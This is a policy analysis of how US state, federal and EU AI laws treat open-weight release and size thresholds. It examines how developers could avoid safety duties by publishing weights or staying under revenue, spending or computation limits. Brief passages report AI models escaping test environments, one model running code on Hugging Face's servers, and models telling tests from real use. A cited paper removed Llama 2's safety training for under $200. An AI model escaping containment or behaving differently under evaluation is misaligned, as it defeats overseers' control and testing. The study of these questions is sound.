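California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how a definition can narrow a duty without an express exemption. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their largest models. Open-source developers objected that nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the copies and modified versions that the developer controlled.

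After publication, a developer would have met SB 1047's shutdown duty by switching off its own servers, even if ten thousand copies kept running elsewhere. The reason for the duty would still have applied, because those copies could do as much harm as the developer's own. Much protection would have been lost, but the duty gave developers little reason to publish, since a company can cheaply stop a model that runs on its own servers. The bill partly made up for the lost protection with a broader duty to take reasonable care against critical harms, which a developer would have owed before releasing a model in any form.

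Duties to secure model weights also lapse when a developer publishes the weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would require a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". California's SB 53 has a similar provision for "unreleased" weights.

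This duty covers only "nonpublic" weights, so it ends once a developer publishes them. Most of it would be pointless by then, because anyone can download the weights. Protection against unauthorised modification would still be useful, however. If an intruder replaced the file on the developer's official download page, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would receive a tampered model, and the developer would have no duty under this clause to prevent that.

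The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is wider in that it includes unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of any frontier model's weights, public or not, so the tampering on the download page would probably qualify. An incident also occurs if a criminal group breaks in and copies the weights, even if it never uses them, but not if the group downloads the same weights after the developer publishes them, because everyone then has permission.

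These clauses are meant to protect the public, which faces the same danger from a criminal group whether the group stole the weights or downloaded them with permission. Yet the clauses distinguish between authorized and unauthorized access, as the law of theft does to protect owners. A developer can therefore end its exposure to this type of incident by giving everyone access.

Illinois SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, has the same gap. It adds "inadvertent release" of weights to the list of critical safety incidents, so a developer has to report an accidental upload to the state's attorney general within 15 days of discovering it, but doesn't have to report a deliberate one.

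The bill's child-safety provisions depend on who operates a chatbot. They concern chatbots that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users. The bill defines a child safety risk as a risk that a frontier developer's model will seriously harm a minor, physically or mentally, when it is part of such a chatbot "operated by the frontier developer". Suppose a developer whose chatbot has five million users publishes the model and closes the chatbot. If another company then offers the same model to the same teenagers, the developer no longer creates a child safety risk under the bill's definition.

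The duty could reasonably pass to the new operator, which can see the conversations and change the product. The bill seems to intend this, because it places separate duties on chatbot providers with annual revenue of at least $25 million. They must assess child safety risks, publish summaries of the assessments and report incidents in which a minor is injured or dies. But the bill's definition limits those risks to chatbots that the frontier developer operates. Read literally, the definition leaves a provider that builds on someone else's published model with no child safety risks to assess and no incidents to report. A court might well reject a reading that leaves these duties without effect, but replacing "the frontier developer" with "any provider" would remove the ambiguity.

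SB 3261 defines "developer" more carefully. A company stops being a model's developer only if it transfers all its intellectual property rights in the model to someone else. An ordinary open licence lets others use the model while the company keeps its rights, so publishing the weights does not release the company from the rest of its duties under the bill.

### Treating release as a new risk

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" has the opposite effect from its security clauses. The definition covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The July text gives releasing a model's weights as one example.

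Suppose a company launches a model through its own service in January. It finds in its risk assessment that the model could help with cyberattacks, but judges the danger acceptable because it monitors requests and bans abusive users. In June it decides to publish the weights. If only new models required an assessment, the company could rely on the one from January, even though it can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies. The definition requires a new assessment because the safeguards have changed, even though the model is the same. This assessment is also a replacement duty, the R in P + D − R > K, so it reduces what the company gains from shedding its security duties.

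How much it reduces the gain depends on details that the July text leaves to others. A release counts only if it "necessitates" a new assessment, and each developer's framework describes how the developer decides whether a substantial modification has occurred. A developer might conclude that releasing a particular model changes little. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria, and could specify that every release of a frontier model's weights counts. Even then, the developer reviews the assessment results and decides whether to go ahead with the release.

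If a developer publishes a model's weights when it first releases the model, there is no earlier deployment to modify. The bill still covers this case because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for copying and modification. A developer's framework therefore has to explain how it decides whether to publish a model, just as it would for a paid service. SB 3261 defines "deploy" in almost the same way but imposes a stricter duty. Before deploying a model, including by publishing its weights, a large frontier developer has to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it may not deploy the model at all if doing so would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

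An earlier open release might still help a later developer in one way under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that its model adds no such risk because people can already get the same help from a published model. A separate clause disregards publicly accessible information, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). The bill's sponsors apparently did not want developers to use one model to justify another, but the limit appears in only one of the two places. SB 3261 avoids the problem because its test is whether the model gives expert-level assistance, regardless of what else is available.

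The sponsors have revised the FRONTIER Act since July, so any of these clauses may have changed. The treatment of open weights depends largely on the definitions in the December version and in that month's other two federal proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. If a developer must test a model or seek approval before "release", and "release" includes letting people copy the weights, the duty covers developers that publish them. If the duty instead falls on companies that offer a model as a service, a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights without offering a service.

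## Whether open release deserves lighter rules

Even if better definitions made clear which duties apply to open-weight developers, people would still disagree about which ones should. Defenders of the White House's exemption think models with published weights deserve lighter rules. Critics think a developer's duties should depend on what its model can do. Some advocates of openness also worry that an exemption rewards developers that are open in name only.

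### What each side argues

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). The developer of a closed model controls both the model and its safeguards, so a review before release examines roughly what customers will use. Once a developer publishes weights, other people make thousands of variants. Oktenli thinks a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days, while users would still believe that the government had approved the model. He also values open weights because they let outside researchers reproduce findings and let operators of critical infrastructure run a model locally instead of sending sensitive data to a supplier. He thinks compulsory testing would favour the largest companies and help China by slowing American releases.

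Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, relies more on competition. He argues that open models hold down prices and may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices from attack. He wants governance to focus on companies that provide access to models, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use before any regulator can. This focus makes sense for a duty to watch for misuse. But if only those companies had duties, a developer could avoid every duty by publishing its weights and closing its service.

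Both writers point out that recent escapes involved closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and run code on the servers of Hugging Face, the repository for open models. The incident is weak evidence for an exemption, because OpenAI had not yet released the models, and every model is closed during testing, even if its developer plans to publish the weights later. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, also escaped its test bed, though it did not enter anyone else's systems.

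MacCarthy regards publication as a separate business decision that should not change a developer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks. He would require any model sold in the US to comply with US safety rules, and would ban models that fail their assessments. Oktenli rejects compulsory review but concludes that "capability should trigger scrutiny", which is close to MacCarthy's principle. They differ mainly on whether scrutiny should be compulsory, and on whether it should come before publication or when someone deploys the model.

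### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming to be open without being open in substance. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, saw a risk of it in the Act's exemption for open models. He objected in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) that the exemption would let these models be less transparent and less well documented than proprietary ones. He argued that companies that wanted to avoid even basic documentation would have a strong incentive to use open licences "while violating their spirit".

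Keller did not think the duties that the exemption lifted were much of a burden, since any well-run open-source project should document its work anyway. He proposed keeping the exemption for open-source systems and dropping it for general-purpose models. He did not ask for a stricter definition of openness, and noted that the Act's conditions already demanded much more than open-source licences usually do.

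In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse also connected open-washing with the Act. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the criticism that developers market models as open-source while concealing essential design decisions.

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fuller openness is possible, since Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. But an exemption that required the data recipe would exclude all 16 releases.

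A strict definition of open release works well for disclosure duties, because a separate summary for regulators adds little once a developer has published its training data. The definition does not work for duties that protect people from a dangerous model. Publishing the data doesn't help the developer notice or stop an attack, and a developer that publishes both data and weights has given up at least as much control as one that publishes only weights.

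### How much risk an open model adds

One way to judge an open release is by its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the extent to which the release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A release adds little risk if anyone can already get the same help elsewhere, so the size of the gap between open and closed models matters.

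*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model is behind the closed frontier by counting the days since a public closed model first matched its score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

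Other measures of general capability give somewhat different figures. The research group Epoch AI lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, and put it about eight months behind.

The gap in hacking skill is more relevant to the White House's framework. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it four to seven months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, so developers'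 private models may be further ahead.

Open-weight models have therefore been trailing closed ones, which partly supports Oktenli's side. AISI treats the gap as a few months for defenders to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. An exemption for open models lets their developers end that period without any outside check.

The answer also depends on whether one compares an open model with closed models or with other open ones. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Other open-weight models already scored about the same, so on this measure the release added little to what was already openly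 available.

But small increases can add up over a series of such releases. Suppose a regulator approves any open model that scores no more than 3 points above the best one already published. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher than at the start, even though every release passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI, would avoid the problem.

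Comparing only the capabilities of open and closed models can also hide risk, because a closed model of the same strength is available only under monitoring and only to people its developer has not banned. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks but had far weaker safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.3 could be a similar case. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that its release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, even though a closed model had shown similar skills five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

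In at least one real example of such help, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as part of its defence during the breach by OpenAI's models, though one successful defence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reported that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

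*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open-weight models compared with closed ones as unclear. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available. This uncertainty is a reason to keep requiring open-weight developers to test their models, since the tests would supply the missing evidence.

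Marginal risk is also of little use for judging the risk of accidents. If ten equally capable models are already public, an eleventh may give attackers no new help but still be the only one that tends to break out of its test environment. A developer can find that out only by testing that model.

### Duties a developer can meet before release

Some duties are impossible for a developer after it publishes weights, but many are not:

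| Duty | Can an open-weight developer perform it? |
|---|---|
| Filter dangerous material out of training data | Yes, before training |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Yes, before release |
| Let an auditor or government examine the model | Yes, before release |
| Delay release to fix problems | Yes |
| Publish test results and documentation | Yes, before or after release |
| Correct a fault found later | Partly, by publishing a new version |
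| Monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model | Only on its own service |

Oktenli's objection that variants would make a test obsolete is partly right. Users can remove the safeguards that a developer builds into an open-weight model, so a certificate that the original refuses dangerous requests could mislead people. But a regulator can instead assess how much harm the model could do without its safeguards. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI assessed how well the model would resist tampering. Later training by others can add new abilities, so even a thorough test can't set a permanent upper limit on the harm a model could do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes triggers for retesting when circumstances change.

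MacCarthy also replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave those safeguards out. The comparison is partly fair, but only the developer of a closed model can repair a failed safeguard for every user.

Some precautions may work better than others after a model is openly released. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from a model's initial training data can prevent misuse more robustly, but it describes the available techniques for open-weight models as immature. A rule requiring developers to reach a fixed level of tamper resistance might therefore prohibit open release in practice, whereas a duty to test and report results would not.

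In August 2026 Z.ai showed that an open-weight developer can delay a release for safety reasons. It announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Fasano and colleagues still called the released model's safeguards lax. Z.ai had also published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so its voluntary practice varied between models.

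Oktenli himself wants the government to encourage open-weight developers to provide reproducible capability evaluations, training details, and file hashes, which show whether someone has altered a download. Developers can prepare all of these before release, which weakens the claim that they have little to offer a reviewer. It does not answer his objection to making the review compulsory.

Open models arguably need stricter testing, because publication is irreversible. A developer can't count on correcting a flaw after release, so testing beforehand is worth more to the public. Such testing is also becoming harder. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

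MacCarthy's proposed ban would be harder to enforce than a duty to test. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that people share published weights worldwide within minutes and that a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that a ban could still reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and so keep dangerous models out of ordinary commercial use. Stout also sees legal obstacles. US export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and the emergency-powers law that a president might use instead exempts informational materials. Requiring American developers to test before publication avoids most of these problems, because the weights are still in one place and US courts can reach the developer.

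### Why developers publish weights

Most of the available evidence suggests that companies release model weights for commercial reasons rather than to gain exemptions. Meta released the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, ten months before EU negotiators agreed on the open-source exemption, and its later licences would not have qualified for that exemption. Moonshot announced the open release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, before White House officials described their exemption to companies.

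A company can make money from giving away a model in several ways. Stout describes the familiar strategy of making one product cheap or free to increase demand for another. A cloud company might publish a model and then charge customers for the computers to run it. A newcomer can also use low prices to win customers from established rivals. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 well below the premium models it was challenging, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

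Publishing a model's weights can attract users without help from regulators. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, had open weights. The figure covers only traffic through that service, and Mozilla favours open models.

Companies also decide product by product whether to publish a model's weights. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba published the weights of one Qwen3 model in July 2025 but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through its own service. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. The companies seem to be protecting the products that earn the most. If they mainly wanted to escape regulation, they would have more reason to publish their strongest models, which attract the heaviest duties.

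Regulation can still influence release. Stout quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who describes China's open-weight strategy as partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". Those controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, rather than offering an exemption for publishing.

None of these accounts identifies a developer that published weights to escape a duty. Exemptions may have had no effect, they may be too new to have had one, or companies may have kept quiet about their reasons. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that most open releases so far would have happened without the exemptions. This also weakens the basis for Oktenli's fear that testing would drive developers away from openness. A company that publishes to win customers would probably still publish after a two-week test, though the test might be a greater burden for a small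 developer.

### The release decision as a game

Qiu and colleagues use game theory to work out when an exemption would change a developer's decision. Their game has two players. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it to a particular use, such as reading medical scans. The game proceeds in four steps:

1. A regulator announces an openness threshold and a penalty. Openness runs from 0, meaning no release, to 1, meaning that everything is public and users face no restrictions. The penalty is the cost of the duties that fall on any model below the threshold.
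2. The players bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist chooses how open to make its model.
4. The specialist decides whether to adopt the model and how much to improve it.

Opening up costs the generalist money for documentation and safety work, and it loses revenue because it can no longer charge as much for access. In return it gains reputation and pays less for hosting, since users run the model themselves. It also avoids the penalty if it reaches the threshold. By Qiu and colleagues' formula, the generalist opens its model when

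p > θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁].

Here p is the penalty and θ is the threshold. The original model's performance is α₀, which also sets the cost of opening it fully. The improved model's performance is α₁, which also stands for revenue, and δ is the share of that revenue the generalist gets through bargaining. The generalist's reputational gain is ε and the cost of hosting is c, both per unit of performance.

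In one worked example, the original model has a performance of 0.1, the reputational gain is 0.1 and the hosting cost is 0.05. Without regulation, the generalist keeps its model almost entirely closed, so the specialist can barely improve it, and each player earns about 0.048. If the regulator sets a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens its model to exactly 0.6, the specialist raises its performance to about 0.27, and their earnings rise to 0.058 and 0.109 respectively.

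Under the revenue split the players agree on in the regulated outcome, the generalist opens its model only because of the penalty. The split gives the generalist 97% of revenue, a share that shrinks as the model becomes more open. Without the penalty, the generalist could earn about 0.092 by staying closed, compared with 0.058 by opening. The penalty lowers the payoff from staying closed to about 0.042, so opening becomes the better choice.

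The same example shows that the formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that the finished model performs equally well whether or not the generalist opens it. It therefore leaves out the extra revenue from the specialist's improvements. With the numbers from the regulated example, it gives a break-even penalty of about 0.2, although a penalty of 0.05 was enough.

In the game, a rule has no effect if the generalist would have met the threshold anyway. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, so both players can lose without anyone gaining access to the model. A large enough penalty makes the generalist open the model, but a very high threshold and penalty together can make it withdraw the model. Developers of strong models need a larger penalty to make them switch to open release, because they can earn more from paid access.

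A generalist that opens its model to avoid the penalty will stop exactly at the threshold, since opening it further would cost more and save nothing. A low threshold therefore encourages open-washing, producing models that are just open enough to qualify. A higher threshold requires more openness, but under the formula, doubling the threshold also doubles the penalty needed to make a developer comply. If the penalty stays the same, fewer developers will open their models enough to qualify for the exemption.

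Qiu and colleagues compared the game with two sets of real releases. For 15 AI models, they compared a rating based on users' votes with the share of components that the developer kept closed. Pythia, which had no closed components, scored 893, while Gemini, with 92% closed, scored 1,380. The second set covers 39 models and compares their exam scores by release date. Closed models scored highest in each generation, but Google's Gemma 2 is classed as closed in the data even though anyone can download its weights.

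Both comparisons fit the prediction that developers keep stronger models closed, but they test only the version of the game without regulation. The models in the second set date from 2022 to 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, so they can't show how developers respond to a threshold or a penalty.

The game also leaves out safety. Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, and acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider the risks. In their example, the regulator succeeds when a penalty leads a closed developer to open its model. If that model were dangerous, the penalty would have given the developer an incentive to give up control of it.

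The game also simplifies by including only one generalist, whose revenue depends entirely on how well the finished model performs. It would therefore represent a developer with a good model and weak sales as having a lot of paid access to protect, even though such a developer is among the most likely to respond to an exemption.

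## Exemptions for small developers and small modifications

Many AI rules place their heaviest duties only on developers above a certain size, so a developer with weak sales may be able to avoid some duties without publishing anything. Legislators have measured size by training computation, revenue, spending and headcount. The EU also measures how much one company changes another's model. Each measure gives a company near the threshold a different way to stay below it.

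| Measure | Where it applies | How a company can stay below it | Does safety work count towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | SB 53, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act | Train less, or train more efficiently | Safety training does, testing doesn't |
| Revenue | SB 53, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act | Sell less, or sell later | No |
| Spending on AI | The FRONTIER Act | Cut or postpone any counted spending | Yes |
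| Headcount | EU concessions to smaller firms | Hire fewer people, or use contractors | Yes, if employees do it |
| Share of the original computation | EU rule on modified models | Make a small change | Safety training does |

### Computation and revenue in state laws

SB 53 defines frontier developers by the usual computation threshold of 10^26 operations. It classes a frontier developer as "large" if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack). Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

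Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that these thresholds will lead companies to train models with just under 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Both are possible, but neither gives a company much reason to drop a safeguard.

Staying under a revenue limit is expensive. If the limit were $500 million, a company heading for $510 million would have to turn away more than $10 million in sales. It would do this only if the duties cost more than the profit on those sales. Cutting its safety team would not help, because revenue doesn't depend on what a company spends. A revenue limit does, however, favour giving a model away over selling monitored access to it. A company with $520 million in revenue, $40 million of it from monitored access, would fall to $480 million if it published the weights and closed the service. Few companies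 would give up $40 million for the exemption alone, but the exemption adds to the reward for publishing.

The revenue test has a different weakness because revenue can lag far behind capability. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Such a company is small by revenue however much it spends. The previous-year rule adds further delay. A developer with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 does not become large under SB 53 until January 2028.

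The computation threshold counts some safety work, because the total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) done after the original run. Suppose a developer uses 9.9 × 10^25 operations to build a model and another 2 × 10^24 to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, and skipping the safety training would bring it below the threshold. But shortening the original run by a little over 1% would also do this and would barely affect the product, whereas a model without safety training would be hard to sell. Running a finished model to test it does not count as training, so testing less would not lower the total.

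Critics more often complain that computation is a poor measure of danger. An earlier Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) describes critics' fear that a fixed threshold would cover routine work but miss smaller, more efficiently trained models.

New York's RAISE Act originally dealt with one version of this problem by covering models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one and gets much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The Act also set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. A distilled model that takes 10^24 operations to train is therefore no longer a frontier model in New York, even if it is nearly as capable as the model it imitates.

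The old cost threshold at least excluded most safety work, because it counted only computing costs. Hiring safety researchers, for example, could not push a developer over it.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so three states now have one. A developer that stays under one state's threshold may gain little if another state's law still covers it.

### Headcount in the EU

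The EU AI Act applies its main duties to small firms but makes some of those duties lighter. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) in EU law has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. SMEs can file simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, get priority access to supervised test programmes and face lower maximum fines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

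The fines produce the sharpest jump. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for SMEs. A firm with 249 staff and a turnover of €40 million therefore risks at most €1.2 million. If it hires a safety tester, bringing its staff to 250, the maximum rises to €15 million.

In practice the incentive is much weaker than that. A firm's status changes only after it exceeds the limit for two consecutive accounting periods. The expected fine is also smaller than the maximum. If the firm thinks it has a 1% chance of receiving the maximum in a given year, the 250th employee adds €138,000 to its expected costs. That might deter it from hiring one more person, but it could buy the same testing from a contractor, who would not count as staff. The headcount limit is therefore more likely to shift safety work to contractors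 than to prevent it.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, adds spending to the other measures. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
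| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework; a yearly independent audit; registration; reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The revenue and spending figures cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, spending means what a company pays for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", which includes two safeguards, security and evaluation.

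A hypothetical frontier developer has revenue of $80 million over the 36 months. It has spent $970 million on building models and $40 million on security and evaluation, for a total of $1.01 billion, which puts it in the large tier. If it had spent only $25 million on security and evaluation, the total would have been $995 million and it would have stayed in the bottom tier. It would not have needed a framework, audit or registration, even though its models would have been just as capable and less well tested.

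Cutting safety work saves the developer money with or without the threshold, so the threshold matters only if it changes the developer's decision. Without the threshold, the developer cuts the $15 million of safety work if it values that work, in avoided scandals and more reliable products, at less than $15 million. The threshold raises that cutoff by the cost of the large tier's duties. If the duties cost $5 million, an invented figure, the threshold changes the decision of a developer that values the work at between $15 million and $20 million.

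The developer's spending also has to be close to the $1 billion threshold. If it spends $40 million on safety, cutting that spending can make it exempt only if its other spending is between $960 million and $1 billion. Below that range it is already exempt, and above it the developer would still be covered if it cut all its safety spending. Fast-growing developers pass through this range quickly. A developer whose 36-month total doubles every year goes from $1 billion to $1.04 billion in about three weeks. At 20% growth a year, it takes about eleven weeks.

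Companies such as Google spend far too much for the $1 billion threshold to matter. It could influence developers whose spending has levelled off near it, or who expect to reach it and can postpone a contract. Under the bill, the total is recalculated on the first day of each month, so a developer might delay an outside security test by a quarter to stay under the threshold a little longer. It could also delay buying computers, but that would slow down its next product, while delaying the test might speed it up.

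The very large tier has the same feature on a larger scale. A developer that spends 4% of $10 billion on safety could cut up to $400 million. The duty it would escape is also more intrusive, because the outside organisation must get access to unredacted materials and records. However, few companies are near that threshold, and one with more than $5 billion in revenue has a lot to lose from a serious accident.

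There is a reasonable argument for counting spending on security and evaluation toward the threshold. Total spending is a rough measure of a developer's size, and if safety work were excluded, companies would have a reason to label ordinary work as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. The choice of what to count therefore trades off the risk that developers cut safety work to stay under the threshold against the risk that they relabel other work, and a redrafted threshold would have to address both.

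### Other gaps in the July text

The large tier requires both high revenue and high spending, so some developers are exempt even though they have dropped no safeguards. A developer with $20 billion in AI spending and $49 million in revenue over 36 months would stay in the bottom tier. This gap is bigger than the one created by counting safety work, because it could exempt a very well-funded laboratory for as long as its revenue stays low.

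Developers in the bottom tier may also have less to report than it seems. Their transparency reports must include each catastrophic risk assessment they conducted "pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller developer without one could conclude that it has no assessments to disclose, and the clause does not require it to conduct any.

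The FRONTIER Act also defines an affiliate more narrowly than California's SB 53, which covers companies that control each other "directly or indirectly". The Act mentions only control through an intermediary. Suppose a parent company has spent $700 million on AI and a subsidiary that it owns directly has spent $400 million. Together they have spent over $1 billion, but on a literal reading they aren't affiliates, so neither is large. A court might well reject that reading, since it would exclude direct ownership but include indirect ownership, but adopting California's wording would remove the ambiguity.

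Finally, the official running the scheme could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. Under the bill, the official must consider advances in efficiency, which usually make a given capability cheaper to reach. If a dangerous model came to cost $300 million, its developer would be outside the large tier, and only Congress could change that.

These details come from the July text. Representative Lori Trahan issued a summary of an updated bill on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the revised bill relies on independent verification organisations and leaves stronger state laws in place. They don't discuss its size thresholds, and they note that Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, is not formally on the new one. The spending example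 holds for the bill as introduced, but it applies to the revision only if the definition of AI spending still includes "security, or evaluation".

### Small modifications of large models

The EU also sets a size threshold for companies that modify a model someone else trained. The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model and placed it on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as an indicator of such a change, and the modifier usually has to use more than a third of the amount that went into the original model.

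Removing safeguards takes very little computation. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Their paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reports that they used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, and that the resulting model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

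A standard approximation shows how far below the threshold such a change falls. The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta trained this model on about 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

A third of that is 2.8 × 10^23. Fine-tuning the same model on a million tokens, which is ample for removing its refusals, takes

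6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^6 = 4.2 × 10^17 operations.

The threshold is more than 600,000 times higher. To reach it, someone would have to train the model on about 670 billion more tokens.

A company that fine-tunes a model lightly has no provider duties, whether its changes strengthen the safeguards or remove them. By the test from earlier in the report, this exemption does not reward removing a safeguard, because doing so lifts no duty. It does slightly reward less care near the computation threshold for becoming a provider. If a company adapts a model to a new purpose with 32% of the original computation and then adds 2% for safety training, the safety training makes it a provider.

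If a modifier can't find out how much computation the original model took, the one-third rule sets its limit at a third of the general threshold for that kind of model. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows this figure has a limit of about 1.7 × 10^26, which is 50 times higher. The same modification is therefore more likely to exceed the limit if the original developer keeps the figure secret.

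The Commission had good reasons to set a high threshold. People publish enormous numbers of fine-tuned models, and most of the changes are harmless, such as teaching a model a company's product names. Treating everyone who modifies a model as a provider would overwhelm hobbyists and regulators with paperwork. Computation is also easier to check than a change in risk. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. It presented the figure as an indicator, so officials could still argue that a smaller change had significantly altered a model's risk.

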